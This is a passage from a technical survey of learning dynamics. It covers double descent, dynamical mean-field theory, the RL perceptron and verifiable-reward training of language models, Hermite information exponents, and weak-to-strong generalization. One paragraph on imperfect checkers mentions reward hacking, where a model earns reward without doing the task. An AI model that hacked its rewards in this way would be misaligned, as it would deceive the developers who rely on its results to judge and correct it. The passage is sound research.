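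The errors in the two columns have different causes. With fewer examples than dimensions, the shortest student recovers only the part of w\* that lies in the space spanned by its inputs, which on average has a fraction a of w\*'s squared length. The noise does most harm near a = 1, where the student has barely enough weights to fit every label. The training inputs then have almost no variance in some direction (about 0.002 at a = 1.1), and fitting the noise along it takes very large weights. The noise does less harm well below a = 1, because many students fit the labels exactly and the shortest of them has modest weights, and well above it, because no student can fit all the noise.

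The best ridge penalty removes the peak entirely, so more data causes double descent here only when regularization is poor. But choosing that penalty requires some knowledge of the noise level. A peak can also appear without label noise. Atanasov and colleagues show that when variances come in widely separated groups, the directions a student cannot yet resolve act like noise, and the error can rise and fall several times.

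In plain regression, the number of weights equals the number of inputs. Random-feature models remove this constraint by passing the input through a fixed random layer and training only the layer after it. *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2020) confirmed earlier replica predictions for such models by another method, assuming a conjecture that Gaussian variables can replace the random features. Its formulas closely matched simulations with 400 input dimensions. In both a regression and a classification task, the test error peaked where the training error reached zero, which happened at one feature per example in regression and about 0.4 in classification.

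Near the peak, the limit is also inaccurate for small systems. At a = 1.1, the formula gives 2.5. The exact average is 2.53 for 1,100 examples in 1,000 dimensions, but 5 for 22 examples in 20 dimensions.

### Typical inputs, worst inputs and the path of training

These formulas give the average error over random inputs, and the error on the worst input can be far larger. At a = 2 in the table, without a ridge, the excess error is 0.25. In 1,000 dimensions, the squared error on an input of ordinary length that points along the student's error vector is 1,000 × 0.25 = 250. Random sampling almost never produces such an input, but an optimizer that searches for inputs the student gets wrong can find one.

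The formulas also describe only the end of training. In ridge regression with a positive ridge, every method that reaches the minimum produces the same student, so the choice of method does not affect the final error. But developers often stop training before the minimum, and the saddle-point equations for the minimum have no time variable.

With a non-convex loss, there may not even be a practical way to find the best student. Loureiro gives the example of phase retrieval, in which the labels give the size of the weighted sum but not its sign. Without noise, one example per dimension contains enough information to recover the teacher. However, approximate message passing, an efficient algorithm whose progress follows the saddle-point equations step by step, gets stuck at a poorer solution until it has more data. A slower algorithm succeeds with one example per dimension, but it fails once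 the labels contain noise.

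## Calculating the course of training, with reward for success as the example

The formulas for the final error don't show how fast a student learns, whether it stalls on the way, or whether stopping early would give a better result, which matters when the supervisor is weak. A few differential equations can often describe all of this when the student sees each example only once, but the calculation is much heavier when examples are reused.

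### One pass through the data

The Hebb student is again the simplest case. After each example it adds y·x/√d to its weights, where y is the label. With the teacher's vector scaled so that |w\*|² = d, two numbers describe the student:

M = w·w\*/d and Q = |w|²/d.

The overlap is R = M/√Q. The equations for M and Q come from three observations:

1. One example changes M and Q only by an amount of order 1/d.
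2. Over a stretch of many examples that is still short compared with d, M and Q barely move, while the randomness of the inputs averages out. Only the average change matters.
3. Each input is new, so it is independent of the current weights. The two sums w·x/√d and w\*·x/√d are then jointly Gaussian with variances Q and 1 and covariance M, so the average change depends on nothing except M and Q.

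With time measured in examples per dimension, a, the result is

dM/da = √(2/π)

dQ/da = 2√(2/π)·M + 1.

The 1 is the squared length that every input adds in directions unrelated to the teacher. Starting from zero weights, M = √(2/π)·a and Q = 2a²/π + a, so R = 1/√(1 + π/2a). This is the learning curve found earlier by summing the examples directly. The advantage of the equations is that they also work when each update depends on what the student currently gets right or wrong, as in most learning rules. (For some targets M starts with zero speed, and learning may then need far more examples.)

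The list of overlaps needed to calculate the course of training is not always finite. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026), the student sees its inputs through features learned from a finite dataset, and the equation for each overlap involves further overlaps, without end. The paper cuts the list off at four and approximates the rest. The resulting curves still closely match simulations in 1,000 dimensions.

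### Reused data and dynamical mean-field theory

The third observation fails once an example is reused. When the Hebb student learns from an input x, its weighted sum on that input, w·x/√d, shifts by y|x|²/d, which is about one unit towards the label. On any other input the shift is only about 1/√d. A repeated example is therefore no longer a typical random input, and M and Q are not enough to predict what happens next.

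Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) handles this by following one typical weight through time instead of all d of them. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, derive it by imagining one extra variable added to a very large system. The other variables push on the newcomer in many small random ways, which add up to Gaussian noise. The newcomer also disturbs each of them slightly, and these disturbances return to it later as feedback. Two functions of a pair of times describe both effects:

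- The correlation function C(t,s) is the average over all weights of a weight's value at time t multiplied by its value at time s. Correlation functions set the statistics of the noise.
- The response function χ(t,s) is the average change in a weight at time t after a small unit push at an earlier time s. Response functions set the strength of the feedback, and so give the typical weight a memory.

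A learning problem needs such a pair for the weights and another for the errors on the training examples. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, give the equations for a broad class of models. For gradient descent on the whole training set in very small steps, without a weight penalty, they read

dθ/dt = g(t) − Γ(t)θ(t) − ∫₀ᵗ χₑ(t,s) θ(s) ds

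r(t) = z(t) − (1/a) ∫₀ᵗ χ_θ(t,s) e(s) ds.

θ is the typical weight, r is the student's output on a typical training example, and e is the slope of the loss at that output (for squared error, the output minus the label). Γ is the average sensitivity of e to r. The noises g and z are Gaussian, with covariances Cₑ/a and C_θ. The teacher's weight is an extra, fixed component of θ, and training on small random batches adds one more noise term.

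The lower equation separates learning from memorization. The noise z(t) behaves like the student's output on a fresh input, and the integral is the remaining effect of earlier updates made with the same example. This integral causes the gap between training and test error. The integral vanishes as a grows, because a small batch drawn from a huge dataset almost never contains an example the student has already seen. The equations then reduce to the one-pass equations.

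The equations are circular, since C and χ determine how θ and r behave, and the behaviour of θ and r determines C and χ. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025) sets out the usual way to solve such a system:

1. Guess the correlation and response functions.
2. Draw many random noise histories with the guessed correlations.
3. Run the single-variable equation forward for each history.
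4. Average over the runs to get new correlation and response functions.
5. Mix the new functions with the old ones and repeat until they stop changing.

The amount of computation does not depend on n or d, but it rises steeply with the length of training. For k time steps, each function is a table of k² numbers. According to *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024), one round of the loop takes on the order of k³ operations. Building the solution forward one time step at a time is more stable but takes k⁴ in total. Following training for twice as long therefore takes 8 or 16 times as many operations. Linear regression takes far less computation because the equations reduce to a single integral equation for the training error, from which the test error follows.

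DMFT began as a heuristic, like the replica method. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (2022) proved its equations for a family of gradient methods, and Nishiyama and Imaizumi extended the proofs to a continuous-time approximation of small-batch training. For nonlinear models with batch noise, their proof covers only a limited training time. They also compared the theory with ordinary small-batch training of a logistic classifier on 2,048 examples in 1,024 dimensions. The predicted training and test errors agreed well with the average of ten runs, although this classifier falls slightly outside the theorem's conditions.

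### The RL perceptron

Reinforcement learning is a natural use for the one-pass equations, because the student generates new attempts as it trains. In the RL perceptron of Patel and colleagues, the student answers +1 or −1 to each of the T inputs in an episode. In the strictest version, the episode succeeds only if all T decisions match the teacher's. The student then makes the update

w ← w + (η₊/T√d) · (sum over the episode of decision × input),

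which strengthens whatever it just did. After a failure it does nothing, or, if failures carry a penalty, makes the same update with a minus sign and a step size η₋. This rule simplifies REINFORCE, the most basic method for training a policy from rewards. Patel and colleagues also simulated the exact REINFORCE update and found the same qualitative behaviour.

Let P = 1 − arccos(R)/π be the probability that a single decision is correct, and let a now count episodes per dimension. The equations are

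dM/da = (η₊ + η₋)(1 + R)P^(T−1)/√(2π) − η₋R√(2/π)

dQ/da = √(2Q/π)·[(η₊ + η₋)(1 + R)P^(T−1) − 2η₋] + [η₊²P^T + η₋²(1 − P^T)]/T.

If the length of the student's vector is held at Q = 1, they combine into one equation for the overlap:

dR/da = (η₊ + η₋)(1 − R²)P^(T−1)/√(2π) − R[η₊²P^T + η₋²(1 − P^T)]/(2T).

The first term is the learning signal. The factor P^(T−1) appears because a correct decision earns a reward only if the other T − 1 decisions are also correct. The second term is noise, since every update also pushes the student in random directions away from the teacher.

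With T = 12, a student that starts at chance initially completes a fully correct episode once in 2¹² = 4,096 attempts. Integrating the equation without penalties, for a step size of 1, gives the following course of training.

| Overlap R | Single decision correct | Whole episode correct | Episodes per dimension so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 4,096 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 1 in 960 | 570 |
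| 0.4 | 63% | 1 in 250 | 745 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 1 in 67 | 810 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1 in 16 | 835 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 1 in 6 | 845 |

Raising the accuracy of single decisions from 50% to 56% takes two thirds of the time. Someone watching only the reward would see almost no change for hundreds of episodes per dimension, then a rapid rise. With one decision per episode, the same student reaches an overlap of 0.5 after about 2 episodes per dimension, compared with about 780 here. Patel and colleagues found this plateau in their equations and in simulations with 900 dimensions, and it was longer for larger T.

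The table also shows that a student starting with 63% of its decisions correct skips almost nine tenths of the wait.

### Penalties and partial rewards

One possible remedy is to add a penalty for failure, which produces updates from the beginning. The penalty strengthens the signal in the equation for R by a factor of 1 + η₋/η₊, but it also adds noise after every failure, and nearly every episode fails at the start.

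With T = 13 and a reward step of 1, a penalty step of 0.1 does no harm, and the student settles at an overlap of about 0.96. A penalty step of 0.5 produces two stable end points, at overlaps of about 0.95 and 0.02, and a student that starts at chance gets stuck at the lower one. With a penalty as large as the reward, only an end point near chance remains. Patel and colleagues call the regime with one end point "easy", even where that end point is bad, and the regime with two "hybrid-hard". The hybrid-hard regime shrinks as episodes get shorter and disappears when T is small enough. Learning slows sharply just below the critical penalty, so a penalty meant to speed up training can delay it.

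Partial rewards shorten the plateau more directly. Suppose each correct decision earns a bonus worth one hundredth of the full reward. At chance with T = 12, the signal from the full reward is 1/2,048 of what it would be for a single decision, so the bonus makes initial learning about 21 times faster. Patel and colleagues also modelled a bonus for getting through the first part of an episode. Rewarding only outcomes is appealing because nobody has to judge individual steps, but a bonus for each correct step requires someone or something that can judge them.

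They also derived the best training schedules, in which the episode length grows as the student improves and the step size shrinks. Lengthening the episodes amounts to a curriculum of harder and harder tasks.

### Strict and lax criteria for success

A developer can also make rewards more common by giving them for any episode with at least n correct decisions out of T. A low n speeds up early learning, but the student ends up less accurate, or takes far longer to become as accurate as it would with a higher n.

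The speed of learning depends on how often a single decision makes the difference between success and failure. That happens only when exactly n − 1 of the other decisions are correct. In all other episodes the decision doesn't affect the outcome, and rewarding it lengthens the student's vector on average without turning it towards the teacher. At chance, with T = 12 decisions and n = 10 required for success, a decision makes the difference 55 times as often as under the strict criterion, which requires all 12, so learning starts 55 times faster. But a good student nearly always gets more than nine of the other decisions right, so its mistakes rarely lose it the reward and the learning signal weakens. Under the strict criterion, the signal grows stronger as the student improves.

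Patel, Confavreux and colleagues calculate the long-run effect for a fixed step size and a weight vector that is free to grow. With e for the error, they find

strict criterion: e ∝ √(log a / a)

lax criterion: e ∝ (log a)^(−1/(T−n)).

Increasing training from 10⁴ to 10⁶ episodes per dimension cuts the strict student's error about eightfold. For n = 10 and T = 12, it cuts the lax student's error by less than a fifth.

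Patel and colleagues tested the trade-off in two video games. In one, a modified Bossfight, the player could only move left or right and had to survive for 100 steps while dodging projectiles. They trained policy networks without hidden layers on the 6,720 pixel values, giving some networks four lives and others one. The networks with four lives learned faster at first, but those trained with one life overtook them when both were tested with a single life. The networks trained with one life also had weights that responded more strongly to projectiles. The results, averaged over ten repetitions, have the shape that the theory predicts.

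The evidence from Pong is weaker. The researchers trained deep networks to play the game, rewarding them only if they survived for 30, 50, 70 or 90 steps. Stricter requirements slowed learning, as predicted. But training ended before the networks reached their final accuracy, and those with the 90-step requirement never overtook the others, so the prediction about final accuracy remains largely untested.

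### Checkable rewards in language models

Developers now train language models on mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful answers more likely. The reward is usually one bit for a whole chain of reasoning, so the strict RL perceptron is a rough model of RLVR, where T is the number of steps that must all be right. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) finds a similar law in a different model. Above a fixed floor, the expected reward for a problem of length L falls as the L-th power of a single quantity, as the perceptron's reward is P^T.

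Supervised fine-tuning can give the student a head start like the one in the table. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues placed two stages before the reinforcement learning: pretraining, which learns features from unlabelled data, and supervised fine-tuning, which gives the student a possibly wrong label for every decision. In their equations, fine-tuning shortened the plateau. They then trained OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In runs with three random seeds, the reward at first stayed near zero without fine-tuning and rose sooner with it. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't test the predicted times.

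Their advice on how to divide computing power between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning assumes that the reward is always correct and only the fine-tuning labels contain errors. With 30% of those labels flipped, reinforcement learning alone beats fine-tuning alone once the budget is large, and using both is best at every limited budget they examined. Some of the advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from receiving more accurate feedback.

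It is also unclear which kind of sparsity causes plateaus in practice. In the RL perceptron, a larger T both delays the reward and makes successful sequences rarer. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates these effects in a solvable model of an agent that pursues a target. Learning time grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, because chance hits become rarer, but hardly changes with the number of time steps before the reward. The delay mainly adds a later phase in which the agent straightens its path. Consistent with this, the perceptron's equations show that with T = 12, when six correct decisions are enough for a reward, learning starts 462 times faster than under the strict criterion, even though the reward still comes at the end. On this account, a long chain of reasoning hinders training when few chains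 succeed, and its length alone matters much less.

Current training methods also weight problems differently from the RL perceptron. GRPO, a widely used method, scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same problem. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of open problems, describes recent work that rewrites such methods as maximizing the average of a function F(ρ), where ρ is the model's probability of solving a problem. For REINFORCE, F(ρ) = ρ, whose slope is 1. For GRPO, F(ρ) = 2 arcsin √ρ, whose slope is 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)). A problem that the model solves once in 4,096 attempts thus gets about 64 times the weight it has under REINFORCE. But the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail, because they all get the same score, and a group of 16 answers to this problem contains a success only about 0.4% of the time.

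### Missing parts of the theory

Some of the gaps are in the models themselves. The RL perceptron's decisions do not affect its later inputs, whereas each step of a language model's reasoning depends on the steps before it. The perceptron also chooses between two actions and has no hidden layers. Its inputs are new in every episode, while developers often train language models on the same problems repeatedly. Analyzing training on reused problems calls for something like DMFT, even if the answers are new each time.

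Researchers have begun to derive how many examples simple forms of RLVR need, but in their survey Maleki and colleagues call the extension to high-dimensional models and to group-based methods such as GRPO "largely open". They also ask when a right-or-wrong signal carries enough information to replace detailed labels. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) gives a closed-form equation for the shape of training curves, in which momentum acts as inertia. It notes that earlier formulas are accurate enough for planning, but that their plateaus and timescales are fitted to the data instead of predicted.

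The gap closest to alignment concerns imperfect checkers, which can cause problems even when the reward isn't learned from human judgements. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives differential equations for RLVR with a noisy checker. In these equations, a bad enough checker reverses the direction of learning. For high-dimensional models, Maleki and colleagues consider it an open question whether training with a faulty checker optimises the intended objective or a distorted one, and when the faults lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task.

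## How many examples it takes to find a hidden direction

In the one-pass equations, the Hebb student makes progress from the start because its average update points towards the teacher. For other targets, the average first update is almost zero, and the student may need thousands or millions of times as much data. When inputs are Gaussian, a single whole number determines how the amount of data needed grows with the dimension.

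### The information exponent

A single-index model is a target that depends on the input only through one hidden direction. With the teacher's vector scaled so that |w\*|² = d, as before, the label is

y = f(z), where z = w\*·x/√d,

possibly with random noise added. The function f is the link function, and the perceptron is the case in which f is the sign. Assume for now that the student knows f and only has to find the direction of w\*.

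The Hermite polynomials split f into parts that are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. After the constant He₀ = 1, the first four are

He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

The average of He_j(z)·He_k(z) is zero whenever j and k differ. Any f with a finite average square is a sum of terms c_k·He_k(z), where c_k is the average of f(z)·He_k(z) divided by k!. The information exponent p is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which c_k is not zero.

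The target z has p = 1, as do the sign function and the sigmoid and ReLU functions common in neural networks. The target z² has p = 2. Small changes to the target can change p substantially. For example, z³ has p = 1 because it equals He₃ + 3He₁, but subtracting 3z removes the first-order part and raises p to 3.

### The pull at a small overlap

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, showed that p determines how many examples one-pass gradient descent needs to find the hidden direction. The argument below is for a student that outputs f(z′), where z′ = w·x/√d and w has the same length as w\*.

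1. The sums z and z′ are jointly Gaussian with correlation R, the overlap. For such a pair, the average of He_j(z)·He_k(z′) is zero if j and k differ and k!·Rᵏ if they are equal. The student's average squared error, apart from noise, is therefore 2·Σ k!·c_k²·(1 − Rᵏ).
2. The slope of this error with respect to R is a sum of terms proportional to R^(k−1). When R is small, the term with the lowest k outweighs the rest, so the pull towards the teacher is proportional to R^(p−1).
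3. A random starting vector has an overlap of about 1/√d. (Half the time it is negative, but take the positive case.) With step size η, one example raises R by about η·R^(p−1)/d on average. For p above 2, nearly all the time goes on leaving the starting region, which takes about d^(p/2)/η examples.
4. Each example also moves R at random by about η/d. Over n examples these kicks add up to about η√n/d. If the total exceeds 1/√d, it swamps the small overlap that the student started with, so η can be at most about √(d/n).
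5. Putting this step size into step 3 gives n ≈ d^(p/2)·√(n/d), and so n ≈ d^(p−1).

When p = 1, the pull does not depend on the overlap R, and about d examples are enough. When p = 2, the pull is proportional to R, so R grows exponentially and the student needs about d·log d examples. The table shows the result for d = 1,000, where the starting overlap is about 0.032, and leaves out constant factors.

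| p | Example target | Initial pull, R^(p−1) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | z² − 1 | 0.032 | 7,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 0.001 | 1 million |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, this many examples are sufficient and necessary for a student that rescales its weights to a fixed length after every step. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) extends the lower bound to gradient descent without rescaling.

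The student uses almost all of these examples to reach a noticeable overlap. After that, it needs only on the order of d more, whatever the value of p. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, Ben Arous and colleagues gave students 30,000 examples per dimension to learn z³ − 3z from a random start, and the search used nearly all of them. Students that started with an overlap of 0.5 converged quickly, in runs of 500 examples per dimension. A modest initial overlap also removes most of the delay in the RL perceptron.

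If the student uses the wrong link function, the pull from each Hermite term is proportional to the product of the teacher's and the student's coefficients for that term. A student that fits z² − 1 with a linear function gets no pull, so it moves at random indefinitely. If the second-order coefficients agree in sign but the fourth-order ones disagree, the student can find the direction only partially. In one example from Ben Arous and colleagues, the overlap settles at 0.71.

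### Transforming labels and reusing examples

The training method needs the billion examples, but about d examples contain enough information to identify the direction. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) shows this by analysing a brute-force search over all directions. That search is far too slow in high dimension, so what matters is how close a fast method can get to needing only d examples.

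Part of the saving comes from handling the noise better. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, averaged the loss over a neighbourhood of the current weights, which strengthens the pull near the start and cuts the cost to about d^(p/2). For p = 4 and d = 1,000, that is a million examples instead of a billion. Wei, Damian and Lee (2026), in *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging*, get nearly the same rate by adding noise to the weights and averaging over the whole run. In their method the weights never acquire a noticeable overlap at any single moment, but their time average does. (For even p, the direction appears in the average of the products of pairs of weights.)

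Changing the labels before training gives a larger reduction in the number of examples needed. For the target y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is zero, but a label above 2 can occur only if z is above 2. A student that keeps only the examples with labels above 2, about 2.3% of the total, and averages their inputs gets a vector that points towards the teacher. With 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, this vector has an overlap of about 0.75 with the teacher, whereas one-pass gradient descent on the raw labels needs on the order of a million examples. Cubing the labels also works, because the average of y³·z is 324 rather than zero.

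The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any such transformation of the labels can achieve. For a polynomial link function, it is 2 if the function is even and 1 otherwise, so He₃ and He₁₀₁ both have a generative exponent of 1. An even function gives z and −z the same label, so no transformation of the labels can distinguish them. Damian and colleagues prove that two broad classes of fast algorithm need about d^(k/2) examples when the generative exponent k is above 1. They also give an algorithm that succeeds with that many, or with about d if k is 1.

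Some targets remain hard, such as z²·exp(−z²), for which both exponents are 4. Each label below the maximum comes from one value of |z| below 1 and one above 1, and their contributions to the second-order term cancel. Functions with any higher generative exponent also exist. But the lower bound does not cover every algorithm, and Damian and colleagues note that methods exploiting exact algebraic structure can beat it when labels contain no noise. Heavy noise can make a direction hard to find even if the generative exponent is low, according to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026).

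Nobody has to transform the labels by hand, because gradient descent does so when it uses an example twice. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, explain this with a single unit that outputs σ(w·x/√d) and starts from zero weights. As with the Hebb student, the first update shifts the weighted sum on that same input, here from zero to about ησ′(0)·y, where σ′ is the slope of σ. The second update is then proportional to

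y·σ′(ησ′(0)·y)·x,

so the student is in effect training on a nonlinear function of the label. If σ′ contains a squared term, this function contains y³, which is enough to reveal the direction for He₃.

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* confirms the effect with DMFT and simulations in 5,000 dimensions. With three examples per dimension, two steps on the same batch gave a clear overlap for He₃, while steps on fresh batches gave none. Neither method worked for He₄ in any fixed number of steps, because the target is even. Lee and colleagues proved that with longer training, a two-layer network that reuses data can learn any polynomial of one direction, including even ones, from about d times a power of log d examples. Their proof assumes that the layers are trained one after the other. In their experiments, they trained both layers of a 1,024-unit network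 together on a reused batch, and it learned He₃ from roughly d examples.

The step size has to be large enough for this to work. If η is tiny, σ′(ησ′(0)·y) is almost constant and the second update uses nearly the original label. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) proves that as the step size for the first update on each batch shrinks, the number of examples needed goes from depending on the generative exponent back to depending on the information exponent. It also shows that some targets can be learned from far fewer examples without reusing batches if the network's two layers learn at suitably different speeds. Two developers training the same network on the same data could therefore need very different numbers of examples if they choose different learning rates.

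### Several directions and staircases

A multi-index model depends on a few hidden directions instead of one. Finding one direction can then make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, illustrate this with inputs of ±1 and two targets that depend on the same four unknown coordinates:

staircase: z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

single product: z₁z₂z₃z₄.

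In the staircase, the term z₁ gives the student a first-order signal about the first coordinate. Once the student has learned that coordinate, the term z₁z₂ gives a first-order signal about the second, and each later term does the same for the next coordinate. The single product gives no signal about any coordinate until the student has begun to learn the other three.

The leap is the largest number of new coordinates that any one term introduces when the target's terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the product. For Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, and each new coordinate counts as many times as the order of its polynomial. A single He_p therefore has leap p. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass training takes about d^(leap−1) steps, or about d if the leap is 1. In 1,000 dimensions, that would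 be roughly a thousand steps for the staircase and a billion for the product.

They proved a version of this for certain functions of Gaussian inputs and a two-layer network, under technical conditions on the training. They also trained an ordinary two-layer network on a target with 14 relevant coordinates out of 100. The error fell in sudden drops separated by long plateaus, one plateau for each leap. Adding intermediate terms to a target can therefore greatly reduce the data needed to learn it, much as partial rewards shorten the RL perceptron's plateau. Labels that reflect the simpler parts of a rule as well as the whole could similarly reduce the number of labels a human supervisor has to provide, but nobody has tested this on real labels.

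Reusing data also weakens this barrier. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that reuse could reduce the number of examples needed only to about d^(leap/2). The results on reused batches disproved this by showing that many targets with a large leap need only about d. The exceptions include directions along which the target is symmetric.

### Shifting the mean of the inputs

All these exponents assume Gaussian inputs with mean zero and the same variance in every direction. The assumption about the mean is especially fragile. Suppose the inputs have a nonzero mean whose component along the teacher's direction is b. The teacher then applies f to z + b, where z is still a standard Gaussian. For the third Hermite polynomial,

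He₃(z + b) = He₃(z) + 3b·He₂(z) + 3b²·He₁(z) + b³.

The shift creates a first-order term, 3b²·z, which lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. In general, He_p(z + b) contains the term p·b^(p−1)·z. Subtracting the mean from the inputs does not restore the barrier, because the labels still depend on z + b.

How much the shift helps in practice depends on its size. A Hebb student that subtracts the averages from both inputs and labels, then learns He₄ in 1,000 dimensions, needs the following numbers of examples to reach an overlap of 0.71.

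| Shift b along the teacher | First-order coefficient, 4b³ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never gets there |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 1.6 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 210,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 13,000 |

With a shift of one standard deviation, the student no longer needs the billion examples. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation lowers the information exponent just as much but doesn't usefully help this student. The exponent describes how the number of examples needed grows as d goes to infinity, and at a fixed d the size of the coefficients can matter more.

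Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) proved a version of this argument in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*. They draw each coordinate of the inputs' mean from a standard Gaussian, so the shift b along any fixed direction is also a standard Gaussian. They show that the first-order coefficient is then very unlikely to be close to zero for any nonlinear link function that satisfies some regularity conditions, chiefly a bounded slope. A student can therefore find the direction with about d·(log d)² examples, whatever the exponent, by training on shifted inputs until it has a noticeable overlap with the teacher and then on unshifted inputs. It succeeds about half the time, because half of all random starts point away from the teacher.

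The theorem assumes that the student uses the teacher's link function. For an unknown function, Cornacchia and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which a ReLU network finds the direction with about d²·log d examples. The random shift is also large. Each coordinate of the mean vector is modest, but the whole vector is about √d long, as long as a typical input's deviation from the mean. A random mean vector of length 1 would have a component of only about 1/√d along the teacher, which would leave the barrier in place.

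Random shifts also help when there are several directions. For targets that depend on a fixed number of ±1 coordinates, Cornacchia and colleagues prove that about d² examples are enough when the inputs are given a random bias, regardless of the leap. In their simulations with a six-coordinate target, the plateaus gradually disappeared as the bias increased. For every fixed bias, some targets stay hard, such as a product of coordinates with their means subtracted, but a small further shift makes those easy too. The general multi-index case with Gaussian inputs is still open.

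Gradient descent on real data may therefore still learn a concept that has a large information exponent. The barrier requires an exact cancellation that holds for one input distribution and usually fails for similar ones. Other departures from Gaussian data can also change the exponents' role, and *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data* (Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig, 2023) gives conditions under which one-pass training still finds the direction when the data lack the Gaussian's symmetry.

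The exponent also stops being informative when the learner chooses its own inputs, as in reinforcement learning. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026) studies an agent whose reward is a function of the overlap between its action and a hidden direction. With a cubic reward, the agent needs on the order of d³ trials to get started, even though the information exponent is 1, which would suggest an easy problem. This is because the agent's actions have length 1, so at first both the reward and its slope are tiny compared with the noise. An agent that chooses actions near its current best guess still needs fewer trials, by a factor of d, than any method that fixes its actions in advance.

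### No measurements in language models

No one appears to have published a measurement of an information, generative or leap exponent in a language model. Such a measurement is difficult because the definitions require a known input distribution and a target function that can be expanded in Hermite polynomials, and nobody has either for a concept such as honesty. In real data, the low-order coefficients would also probably be small rather than exactly zero, so the apparent exponent would depend on how many examples the experimenter used.

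The closest measurements concern other quantities. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) finds that a few token positions, mainly the first and last, account for most of the influence on attention heads in four models. This fits the idea that the outputs depend on few variables, but does not show how hard those variables were to find. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures how quickly uncertainty about the next word falls as the context gets longer, and uses the result to predict learning curves. The exponent of this decline describes the text, whereas the information exponent describes a target function. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) applies information and generative exponents to a reward model with a weaker supervisor, but tests its theory only on synthetic data.

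No one can convert d^(p−1) into a number of human labels for a real system without a measured exponent. The staircase mechanism is easier to test, because an experimenter can add or remove intermediate steps in a task and see whether the plateaus change.

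## Learning from a supervisor weaker than the student

A Hebb student that trains on a biased supervisor's labels ends up with exactly the supervisor's error, however much data it gets. If AI systems learned from people this way, they could never become more reliable than the people who label their data. In 2023, a team at OpenAI found that language models trained by a weaker supervisor often do better than that supervisor. Theorists have since found several ways much simpler students can do the same, and conditions under which they fail.

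### The 2023 experiments

To study the problem in a form they could measure, Burns and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels and recorded its answers to new questions. This model was the supervisor.
2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those answers.
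3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the third model the student had recovered. If the supervisor scores 60%, the third model 80% and the student 70%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but recovered almost none with the smallest supervisors. When the task was to predict which of several chatbot answers people prefer, using the data behind ChatGPT's reward models,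 students usually recovered only about 10%. This is the least encouraging result for alignment, because developers train their systems with reward models of this kind.

Two changes to training helped on some tasks. The first adds a term to the loss that favours confident predictions by the student, even when they contradict the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it slightly hurt smaller students. The second trains a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the previous one. This worked well on chess and helped a little on the language tasks, but made no difference to reward modelling.

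### Errors that the student cannot represent

The simplest explanation assumes that the student trains only its last layer, so the functions it can produce form a linear space. With squared error and unlimited data, the student projects the supervisor's labels onto this space, which means it learns the function in the space that is closest to those labels.

Let f be the true function and f + e the supervisor's labels, and split each of f and e into a part inside the student's space and a part outside it. The parts are uncorrelated, so their average squares add up:

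supervisor's error = |e inside|² + |e outside|²

student's error = |e inside|² + |f outside|²

gain = |e outside|² − |f outside|².

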